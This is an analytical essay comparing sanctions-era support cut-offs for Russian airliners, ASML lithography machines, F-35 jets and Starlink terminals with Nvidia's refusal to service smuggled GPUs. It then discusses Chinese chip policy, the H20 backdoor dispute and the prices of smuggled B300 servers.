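After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Boeing suspended parts, maintenance and technical support for its Russian customers, and Airbus suspended support services and spare parts. EU and UK rules barred other companies from selling aircraft parts to Russia, and the United States heavily restricted exports, according to *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions* (Matthews, Joyner and colleagues, 2025). Russian airlines kept the aircraft, hundreds of which belonged to foreign leasing companies. The restrictions applied to every airline in Russia, so nobody had to compile a list of aircraft serial numbers.

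Shortages appeared within months, but so did ways around them. *How Russia keeps its fleet of western jets in the air* (2023), a Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail, describes a Ural Airlines A320 that was grounded in November 2022. Three days later, a navigation part from the American company Northrop Grumman, with a declared value of over $250,000, reached Russia. The jet was flying again within another week.

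IStories' *Why Russian Airplanes Keep Flying despite the Imposed Sanctions* (2023) found that Russian airlines mostly avoided dismantling aircraft or fitting unofficial parts, because they could import genuine parts through other countries. Russian officials had expected more dismantling, and said airlines could take apart about 30% of the fleet to get enough parts to last until 2025. If airlines had fitted unofficial parts, airports outside Russia would probably have refused the aircraft.

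Journalists have tried to add up these imports from customs records, with quite different results:

| Count | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| IStories, original Boeing and Airbus parts | March 2022 to March 2023 | At least $189 million |
| Reuters, aircraft parts for Russian airlines | May 2022 to June 2023 | At least $1.2 billion |
| Yle, Boeing and Airbus parts | February 2022 to September 2024 | Up to €1 billion |

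Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, counted about 4,000 shipments and more than 360 companies, according to Air Data News' *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts*. Reuters' figure is larger than Yle's, although it covers a period less than half as long, so the journalists presumably included different kinds of parts. The true total is uncertain, but all three counts show a steady supply, with the United Arab Emirates as a major route.

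Goods from Western companies also reached Russia through India. Matthews and colleagues traced over 700 such cargoes, worth more than $50 million, sent between January 2023 and September 2024. Many of the middlemen were small firms that had barely exported before the war. One had started as a clothing retailer and began trading aircraft parts in 2023. The United States sanctioned several of these firms in October 2024, but a Delhi lawyer expected many of them to carry on.

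Smuggling parts was also fairly cheap. Emails obtained by American investigators described the sale of a $500,000 cockpit display on which three middlemen stood to make a total of $60,000, or 12%. The smugglers would have had other costs, but 12% is far below the premium of nearly 100% that Chinese buyers have paid for B300 servers. The journalists traced individual parts by matching serial numbers and cargo documents in import and export records. Investigators could trace GPU modules the same way, though the journalists' method worked only after the parts had arrived.

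By the summer of 2026 the shortages had reduced the working fleet. The Russian newspaper Kommersant counted 130 grounded aircraft out of 673 at the 11 largest airlines, or 19%, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). Experts consider roughly 10% normal, so the excess is about 63 aircraft, or 9% of the fleet. Over a little more than four years, that is slightly more than 2% a year. This may be an underestimate, because the 673 may not include aircraft that airlines have completely dismantled.

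Individual airlines differ widely from the average. The state-controlled Aeroflot group had 37 of its 349 aircraft grounded, which is close to normal, and its budget airline Pobeda was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s. S7, the largest private airline, had grounded 33 of its 104 aircraft. Airlines with more of the newer Western aircraft have had the most trouble getting engines, parts and maintenance, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026).

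S7's main problem is its engines. Many of its newer Airbuses use a Pratt & Whitney model with a manufacturing defect that has also grounded hundreds of jets at other airlines. Those airlines can send the engines to an approved workshop, but S7 can't. So the cut-off hurts most where the equipment has a fault that only its manufacturer can fix.

TASS (2026) reports that Russian airlines still carried 30.8 million passengers in the first four months of 2026, only 1.2% fewer than a year earlier. The government seems to expect worse, since it has asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance. Those would be Airbus or Boeing jets, so Vietnamese airlines that agreed could face sanctions themselves, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

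Russian airlines' safety record has worsened, although it is hard to say how much of this is due to missing parts. Incidents involving Russian airliners quadrupled in 2025 (The Moscow Times (2025)). The year's deadliest crash, which killed 48 people, is weak evidence about the loss of Western parts, because the aircraft was a Soviet-designed An-24 built in 1976 and investigators thought crew error the most likely cause. Azur Air is a better example. Regulators restricted its operating certificate in March 2026 after a series of incidents with its Boeing 757s and 767s, and sent back its first plan for fixing the problems because the plan treated airworthiness as a formality (Charter97 (2026)).

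### ASML's machines in China

ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It is the only maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers instead use ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, many of which they bought before there were any restrictions on their sale.

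Governments restricted exports of DUV machines in stages. The Netherlands began requiring a licence for the better models in September 2023. A month later the United States restricted two mid-range models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contain American parts. The Dutch took over licensing those two in September 2024, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

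These licences also apply to support for machines already in China. The Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that ASML needs one to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted models it sold earlier (Taipei Times, 2024). However, the government can require a licence and still grant it. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch would let ASML's servicing licences lapse at the end of the year (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Less than two weeks later the ministry indicated that it planned no additional servicing restrictions. Earlier Dutch governments had also departed from American policy on maintenance in China, according to Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US*.

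There is therefore no count of ASML machines that have stopped for lack of support. The nearest thing to a test came in October 2022, when BIS barred American citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China. US toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. YMTC's expansion suffered, but the company kept producing and later launched more advanced memory chips. It could turn to other foreign suppliers and a growing domestic equipment industry, so its experience is only a rough guide to what would happen without ASML.

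A bill now before Congress would go much further. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 with sponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The first draft, published as the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), defined servicing broadly enough to include repairs, remote diagnosis, training, and software or firmware updates. It gave allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would require a licence for any servicing at covered factories, including those of Huawei and Hua Hong, and would refuse to grant one. The draft also claimed US authority over foreign equipment with any American content.

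Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but would have to certify that this served national security despite the risk that China would use the delay to stockpile equipment. Any cut-off the target can foresee carries the same risk. Chinese chipmakers could have had up to eight months to buy parts after the bill became law, on top of the months Congress spent debating it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by 22 July (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026). The Dutch government has since formally rejected the bill (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

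Much of the objection is about money. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The Next Web reports that China provided 33% of the company's revenue in 2025, and that ASML expects this share to fall to about 20% in 2026 even without the new law.

House and Senate leaders agreed to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. By then, negotiators had softened the servicing ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If that wording passes, ASML will need approval from two governments to service the same machine, and the effect will depend on how often the United States grants permission.

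### The F-35

The F-35 is an American fighter jet that more than a dozen allied countries have bought or ordered. In early March 2025 the United States briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. European politicians began asking whether Washington could also disable their jets. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the F-35 was more than a rumour. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch, and the Belgian and Swiss armed forces also denied that anyone could disable their aircraft remotely.

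Nobody has produced evidence that a kill switch exists, but most buyers can't rule one out because they can't inspect all the software. Nvidia's customers are in the same position.

F-35 operators' dependence on American support is much better documented. Each aircraft carries mission data files that let it recognise enemy radars and missiles, and most operators rely on laboratories in the United States to update them. Maintenance crews plan their work and order parts through an American-run logistics system. Many spare parts come from a shared international pool that the Pentagon manages, so a country doesn't necessarily own a stock it can use as it likes. Israel negotiated more independence than other buyers, including the right to add its own systems.

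An F-35 that lost this support would still take off, but its mission data would become less reliable as adversaries changed their radars. Aircraft would be grounded one after another as parts ran out, which might not take long. The US Government Accountability Office found that only about 55% of the American F-35 fleet could perform its missions in March 2023, largely because of slow repairs and a shortage of parts. A country cut off from parts and repairs would do considerably worse than the United States, which controls the supply.

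Washington hasn't refused parts or software for any F-35 in European service, so there is no measured result. It has taken related steps against other countries:

- In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and kept the jets that Turkey had already paid for in the United States.
- During the pause in March 2025, it reportedly stopped updating the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16s. The jammers still worked, but each change to a Russian radar would have made them less effective. The pause ended within days, too soon to measure any loss.
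- After the 1979 revolution it cut off Iran, which had received 79 F-14 fighters. Iran stripped some jets, smuggled parts and learned to make others, and it still had a few F-14s flying more than 40 years later. In 2007 the Pentagon began shredding its own retired F-14s to keep their parts out of Iranian hands.

Iran's experience shows that a determined state can keep complicated machines running almost indefinitely, but only a small part of the original fleet. The F-35 would be harder to sustain this way because much more of it is software.

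The fear affected some purchases but not others. Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. Denmark, which was then resisting Trump's demands for Greenland, announced two months later that it would buy 16 more F-35s.

### Starlink terminals in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, requires a terminal (a small dish) and an account. SpaceX says it doesn't sell to Russia, but according to Nordsint's *A mistake in the declarations* (2026), Russian forces bought terminals through other countries and activated them with accounts registered there, often in Europe. They used the terminals to send video from the front to their commanders, and later to steer drones. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes how Starlink let Russian drones threaten supply lines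 deep behind the front.

On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Ukraine and SpaceX responded quickly, according to The Insider's *No connection*. By 31 January terminals had stopped working at speeds above 90 km/h, a limit aimed at drones. On 2 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that only registered terminals would keep working in Ukraine. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) records that SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February.

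SpaceX could cut off Russian terminals because a Starlink terminal is useless without the satellites. The company can see exactly where each terminal is, an internet engineer told Euromaidan Press (*Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, 2026), and every terminal is tied to an account. Ukraine listed the terminals it approved and SpaceX refused service to all others, so Ukraine didn't have to find the Russian ones.

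Legitimate users had to register their terminals to keep service, soldiers through a military computer system and civilians at public service centres. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, and only half had come through official channels, so officials had many to check. At first they updated the whitelist only once a day, so applicants had to wait, according to Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*. Ukrainian units that were slow to submit their privately bought terminals also lost service (UNN's *Starlink terminals on the whitelist are working*). Serhiy Beskrestnov, who advised the defence minister on the project, said there were no serious problems overall because the vast majority had registered in time.

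Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by 75%, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. Some of that drop must have come from Ukrainians who hadn't registered yet, so the figure overstates how much the Russians had been using.

The military effects are harder to measure. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day in the following week. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually busy and the comparison exaggerates the fall. Ukrainian forces also retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week by one calculation, or 49 by a more cautious one. NATO officials attributed the gains to Russia's loss of Starlink, though Ukraine had also moved large numbers of troops to the area. The clearest change was in long-range drone strikes.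 Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly posted videos of such strikes, posted none in the first weeks after the cut-off.

Russian units switched to radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cable. By 9 February they were sending large numbers of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. Soldiers complained that the Yamal dishes were big, expensive, slow and easily knocked out of position by wind. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its communications.

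Others tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. UNN's *Russian troops are increasingly bypassing Starlink blocking through accounts of Ukrainian citizens* reports that such terminals sold for more than 100,000 roubles (roughly $1,200). Ukraine's security service, the SSU, has arrested several people for arranging registrations, including an army deserter who involved ten acquaintances. Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

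The paid registrants served the same purpose as the front companies that buy GPUs in Malaysia, but they were easier to counter because SpaceX could switch off a terminal as soon as someone discovered who was really using it.

### Comparison with GPUs

| Equipment | Need for a live service | Rate of wear | Difficulty of copying parts | Ease of smuggling parts or units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs | None | Low to moderate | Very hard to make, often possible to repair | Easy |
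| Western airliners | None | High, with fixed inspection and replacement limits | Moderate for simple parts, very hard for engines | Easy for parts, hard for aircraft |
| ASML's DUV machines | None, but regular visits by engineers | High | Very hard | Possible for parts, hard for machines |
| F-35 | Partial, for mission data and logistics | High | Very hard | Hard |
| Starlink terminals | Total | Low | Nobody can copy the service | Easy, but useless without an account |

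Russian airlines are the closest guide to what refusing parts and repairs will do to smuggled GPUs. Airliners and GPUs both keep working without the supplier's permission, and both need parts that their owners can't make. Owners of both have responded by taking parts from dead units and importing others through countries that don't enforce the restrictions. Software blocks have worked no better against Russia. In 2024, users could get around Nvidia's block on driver downloads in Russia and Belarus with a VPN.

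The excess groundings in Russia amount to slightly over 2% of the fleet a year. A GPU fleet would shrink at about that rate if 9% of GPUs failed each year and the owner restored three quarters of the failed ones. This similarity makes a loss near the lower end of the 1% to 9% range more plausible, though it doesn't prove that Chinese repairers restore three quarters. A grounded jet may fly again once its airline finds an engine, so the permanent loss in Russia could be smaller.

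GPU owners would probably cope with a cut-off more easily than airlines do. An airline must replace many parts after a set number of hours, even if they still work, because a failure in the air could kill people. A GPU can run until it breaks, and then the owner loses at most a day's work. A spare GPU module is also a complete new GPU, so smugglers can use the same goods to enlarge a fleet or repair it. Russian airlines, by contrast, can get a navigation unit through Dubai but can't easily replace a whole Airbus.

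Russian airlines have one advantage over Chinese GPU owners, because airliners use parts from hundreds of manufacturers, and dealers and repair shops all over the world stock them. Only Nvidia makes GPU modules, so if the United States got much better at stopping GPU smuggling, Chinese owners would have fewer alternative suppliers than Russian airlines have had.

The contrast between Pobeda and S7 suggests that a cut-off would hurt owners of newer GPUs most. Like Pobeda's 737s, the H100 is a common, well-understood model with plenty of used parts available. A rack of GB300s is more like S7's newer Airbuses. If Blackwell systems turn out to have a serious hardware fault that Nvidia corrects by replacing modules, customers who bought from smugglers won't get the replacements. A cut-off could then do more damage in a few months than ordinary wear would in several years.

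ASML's machines are a worse guide, even though they belong to the same industry. According to The Next Web, the argument behind the MATCH Act is that a lithography machine costs $200 million and needs years of service from its manufacturer, whereas middlemen can reroute a chip. By that reasoning, a servicing ban should work better on ASML's machines than on GPUs, so success there would not be evidence that Nvidia's policy will succeed.

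The Starlink cut-off is the closest precedent for offline licensing, because the supplier can stop each unit by withholding something it constantly needs. The cut-off took effect within days, and people mainly got around it by obtaining approval under false names. A licence lock would probably face the same workaround, and a regulator can't locate a GPU as easily as SpaceX can locate a terminal.

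Nvidia could still use Ukraine's method for the support it already controls. Under its present policy, a diverted GPU can be replaced until someone identifies it as diverted. Nvidia could instead replace modules only in servers that a customer has registered and shown to be in the right place. Honest owners would have more paperwork, and some would register late and have to wait for repairs. But Nvidia could refuse parts for smuggled GPUs without waiting for investigators to find them.

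## How customers, competitors and governments respond

If Nvidia required owners to register before getting a repair, honest owners would have to trust it not to refuse them later. In November 2026, Nvidia's terms for new servers changed quickly for its lawful customers in Southeast Asia. Customers who depend on Nvidia for spare modules have reason to worry that the same could happen to them.

### Lawful customers

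Early that month the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the rule covered only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. A Singaporean group told the newspaper that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would certainly hurt business (Sputnik, *媒體：英偉達要求數據中心客戶減少對華業務*, 2026). Because the rule was unwritten, cloud companies had no text to check their contracts against.

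*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 26 November, sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Nvidia had also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), which summarises another *Financial Times* report. In under four weeks, the share of business that a Malaysian cloud company could do with Chinese customers had fallen from 49% to zero, and even a company with no Chinese customers might not receive its servers. It is unclear how long the halt will last, or whether it covers replacement modules.

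In March, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to consider suspending every active export licence for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They were reacting to the Supermicro indictment, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Most of the licence holders presumably had nothing to do with that case.

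For a large operator, proving compliance probably costs less than this uncertainty. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, is free. If a company with 100 servers at $550,000 each hired a compliance officer for $150,000 a year, the salary would equal about 0.3% of the hardware's price each year. A university with four servers would have to spread the same salary over far less hardware.

Honest owners could also fail a location check. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that participants in a working group described early location checks as accurate to within a few hundred miles. Hanoi is less than 125 miles from the Chinese border, so a check that coarse couldn't confirm that a lawful data centre there was outside China.

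The effect on resale value depends on how much a buyer knows about a server's history. Suppose a buyer thinks a $400,000 used server has a 2% chance of being listed, and expects a listing to halve its value. That risk would justify a discount of $4,000. At a 20% chance, the discount would be $40,000, and an honest seller would gain a lot from a register that could confirm the server was not listed.

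So far, the rules on who may use the chips have affected the second-hand market more than doubts about support have. Since the remote access rule took effect, sellers have offered thousands of B300s that were meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the surge was a direct result of the rule. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres are also trying to rent spare capacity to American buyers, and that rental prices have dipped.

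### The H20 backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip and hand over documents. In a statement that TRT World quotes in translation, the regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It didn't name the experts or describe a flaw.

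heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* connects the remark about lawmakers to the bipartisan bill of May 2025 on tracking chips. That is weak evidence against the H20, since Congress would have less reason to require tracking if the chips already had it. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", in a statement carried by CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Under Chinese law a summons isn't normally a penalty, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains, so the H20 remained legal to buy.

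The regulator had a stronger case on tracking than on remote shutdown, which nobody has publicly demonstrated on an H20. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has acknowledged that it can estimate a GPU's location from the delay in the GPU's messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia later developed software that shows which country a chip is in. Tang and Tran write that this software appears to work only on Blackwell chips, and the H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation.

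The timing suggests that security wasn't the only motive. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 sales. The regulator could have raised the matter at any time since the chip went on sale in 2024. But Chinese companies were about to resume ordering H20s, which made it a natural time to ask whether the chips were safe.

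### Later instructions to Chinese companies

In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that some officials had taken offence at remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He had said that America wasn't selling China even its third-best chips and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In September the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese chips were now as good as the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed.

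In November 2025 China banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. When the United States began licensing the much stronger H200 two months later, Chinese officials approved imports selectively. According to Tang and Tran, they reportedly required buyers in some cases to buy domestic chips as well, under a "70:30" ratio. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese customs had frozen imports of legally approved chips.

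Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the stock in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, over six times those quarterly sales.

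On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't give a reason. In late 2026, Nvidia therefore has US permission to sell H200s to ten Chinese companies but isn't doing so.

### Why Chinese companies buy domestic chips

Export limits, industrial policy and fear of remote control all push Chinese companies towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, though each produces different evidence.

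Export limits are probably the largest cause. They began almost three years before the backdoor dispute, and a company that can't buy a B300 needs an alternative, whatever it thinks of Nvidia's firmware. An April 2026 Reuters report, which appears in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% and AMD's at 4%, leaving 41% for other companies, presumably mostly Chinese ones. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, describes Nvidia's share before September as nearly zero. The figures conflict unless the lower one counts only new, legal sales.

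Industrial policy best explains why China rejects chips that the United States would let it have. The ban in state-funded data centres covers all foreign AI chips, although the regulator had accused only Nvidia's of having backdoors. The purchase ratio is even stronger evidence, because an H20 with a backdoor is no safer if its owner also buys a Huawei chip. The ratio might also have a security purpose, since it would limit the damage if someone switched off the foreign chips, but it mainly guarantees sales for domestic manufacturers.

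There is little sign that fear of remote control has changed what private companies want to buy. Large internet companies took H200s when they could get them. Buyers of smuggled B300s, who would be obvious targets of a kill switch, have bid the price up to several times the American level. Many Chinese technology companies do avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books, but Reuters' sources attributed this to fear of US sanctions. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's biggest technology companies were also rushing to get Huawei's chips in April, after a new AI model suggested the chips could perform very well.

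Chinese officials may sincerely worry about relying on American chips. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 simply by requiring a licence, and allowed them again in July. After seeing this, officials could conclude that such reliance is risky even if they never find a backdoor. Refusing repairs and updates adds to that worry, even when the refusals affect only smuggled units.

A real licence lock could have a much larger effect than the alleged backdoor did. Tom's Hardware argues that if China was this wary when it only suspected tracking hardware, a legal requirement for tracking could seriously obstruct Nvidia's sales there. Tang and Tran similarly argue that each extra layer of monitoring imposed on buyers gives China more reason to build its own computing capacity, which shortens the time that American companies have any influence over Chinese AI. This argument is weaker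 when the Chinese government is already excluding the chips. In February, Tang and Tran themselves found that the offer of H200s didn't appear to be slowing China's push for domestic chips.

### Revenue and rival suppliers

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China, including Hong Kong, or 13% of its revenue. When the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company now excludes Chinese data-centre sales from its quarterly forecast. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

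Losing China hurts Nvidia less now than those figures suggest. Kress expected strong results despite the remote access rule, because demand for Nvidia's chips far exceeds supply. If a data centre with Chinese customers doesn't buy a B300, Nvidia can sell it to someone else. H200s would be harder to sell elsewhere, since American data centres are already retiring them. If supply catches up with demand, each lost market will matter more, and so will Nvidia's reluctance to add controls that deter buyers.

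Part of that reluctance comes from competition. If only Nvidia's chips had a licence lock, buyers in Europe or the Gulf who disliked it could turn to AMD. If the law required the same lock from all American suppliers, they would have to look to China, where manufacturers can't yet meet demand at home. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that US rules would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. For the next few years, Nvidia would therefore lose far fewer customers under a uniform rule than by acting alone, though this protection would weaken as Huawei's output grew.

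A company already restricted by a rule has good reason to want its competitors bound by it, and Nvidia's recent conduct fits this reasoning. On 30 November it said it was applying the remote access rule worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to put the rule into law. It also asked Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that this is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Huang was due before Congress the day after the announcement, so politics may have motivated it as much as competition did.

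Uniform rules wouldn't remove every bad incentive. A supplier gets paid for a server whether it stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shanghai, so suppliers would still gain from not checking their customers too closely. Audits and penalties would have to counter that incentive.

### Could stronger controls open markets?

Some supporters of controls built into chips argue that these controls would let Nvidia sell more. BIS refuses some exports because it can't tell what will happen to the chips afterwards. It might approve those exports if it could check on the chips or disable any that were diverted.

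The H200 gives this argument some support. After BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, with conditions on testing and screening, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales in a single quarter. However, the conditions probably didn't cause the change of policy. Trump announced the sales after months of lobbying by Huang, and BIS wrote the conditions afterwards. Tang and Tran also doubt that anyone can enforce the conditions once the chips are in China.

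The H200 also shows where the argument is weak, since the buyer's government has to agree to the sale too. About 600,000 chips reached Hong Kong with American approval but went no further. Stronger controls would make the United States more willing to sell but could also make China less willing to buy.

In Southeast Asia the argument is much stronger, because the obstacle there is American suspicion of diversion. A Malaysian data centre that can't get servers would probably accept location checks in return for deliveries. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought it "quite doable" to make exports to overseas data centres subject to conditions such as approved locations, screened users and audits. Nvidia could test this by resuming shipments first to customers whose existing GPUs all report to Fleet Intelligence. That would give customers a reason to install the tool, and honest companies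 wouldn't have to wait until Nvidia trusts the whole region again.

### Prices of smuggled servers

Nvidia has repeatedly warned buyers that smuggled systems get no support, but reported prices for smuggled servers have risen far above those elsewhere. If the warnings deterred buyers, these servers should sell at a discount. The June figures below come from TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, and the November figures come from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

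| Date | B300 server in China | Price elsewhere | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 | TechSpot |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 | Sputnik |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Not given | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

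These prices aren't strictly comparable. Using April's US price of $550,000 would lower the June ratio from 2.8 to 2.0. The October report describes a "rack-scale" system, but a price of $600,000 fits an eight-GPU server, since a full rack costs millions. The November figure is the top of a range, and sellers don't always get what they ask. Even so, the increase is too large to be explained by differences in reporting.

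The premium reflects scarcity and buyers' confidence that a server will pay for itself. It doesn't show that support is worthless to them, since a smuggled server that came with support might sell for even more. We can estimate how much more by assuming that a server's value depends only on how much its GPUs can compute over three years. An owner without Nvidia's parts would lose about 1.5% of that computing if 1% of GPUs failed each year, and about 13% if 9% failed. A server that sells for $2.8 million without support would then be worth roughly $40,000 to $415,000 more with it. A difference of this size would be hard to spot in a price that nearly tripled between April and October.

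The timing also suggests that supply drove the price. Nvidia was already refusing support in July 2025, before the B300 shipped, so the policy can't explain the later price rise. Reuters' sources attributed the scarcity to the Supermicro prosecution in March 2026 and said uncertainty over H200 exports had pushed the price up further. Used A100 servers tripled in price to about 600,000 yuan by June, according to James. Most are well past any three-year warranty, so their buyers evidently cared more about getting hardware than about Nvidia's support.

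Rents give a better idea of how long a smuggled server has to last to pay for itself. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan would need about 37 months to recover the price, not counting electricity and staff. If 9% of the GPUs failed each year without repair, and the rent fell in proportion, it would take about 44 months. Losing support would therefore delay profit by about seven months, a serious cost for a middleman who borrowed to buy the server.

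At April's rent, a buyer would need more than eight years to recover October's purchase price. Rents may have risen steeply, or the buyers may be AI companies that need the servers for their own work and can't get enough computing power any other way. It's also possible that few servers sell at the highest prices.

The price gap could also draw some of the B300s now for resale into the smuggling trade. Tang and Tran predicted in February that tighter limits on renting chips abroad could push Chinese companies towards buying smuggled ones. The highest reported price did rise after the remote access rule, though one month's figures aren't enough to establish the cause. One vendor in Shenzhen says that Russians and Iranians also buy Nvidia chips from him, according to Stan. A data-centre company in Asia that can no longer use a $600,000 server as planned could make a large profit by selling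 it to a smuggler. Whoever ends up with the server, rather than the company, would then have to do without Nvidia's support.
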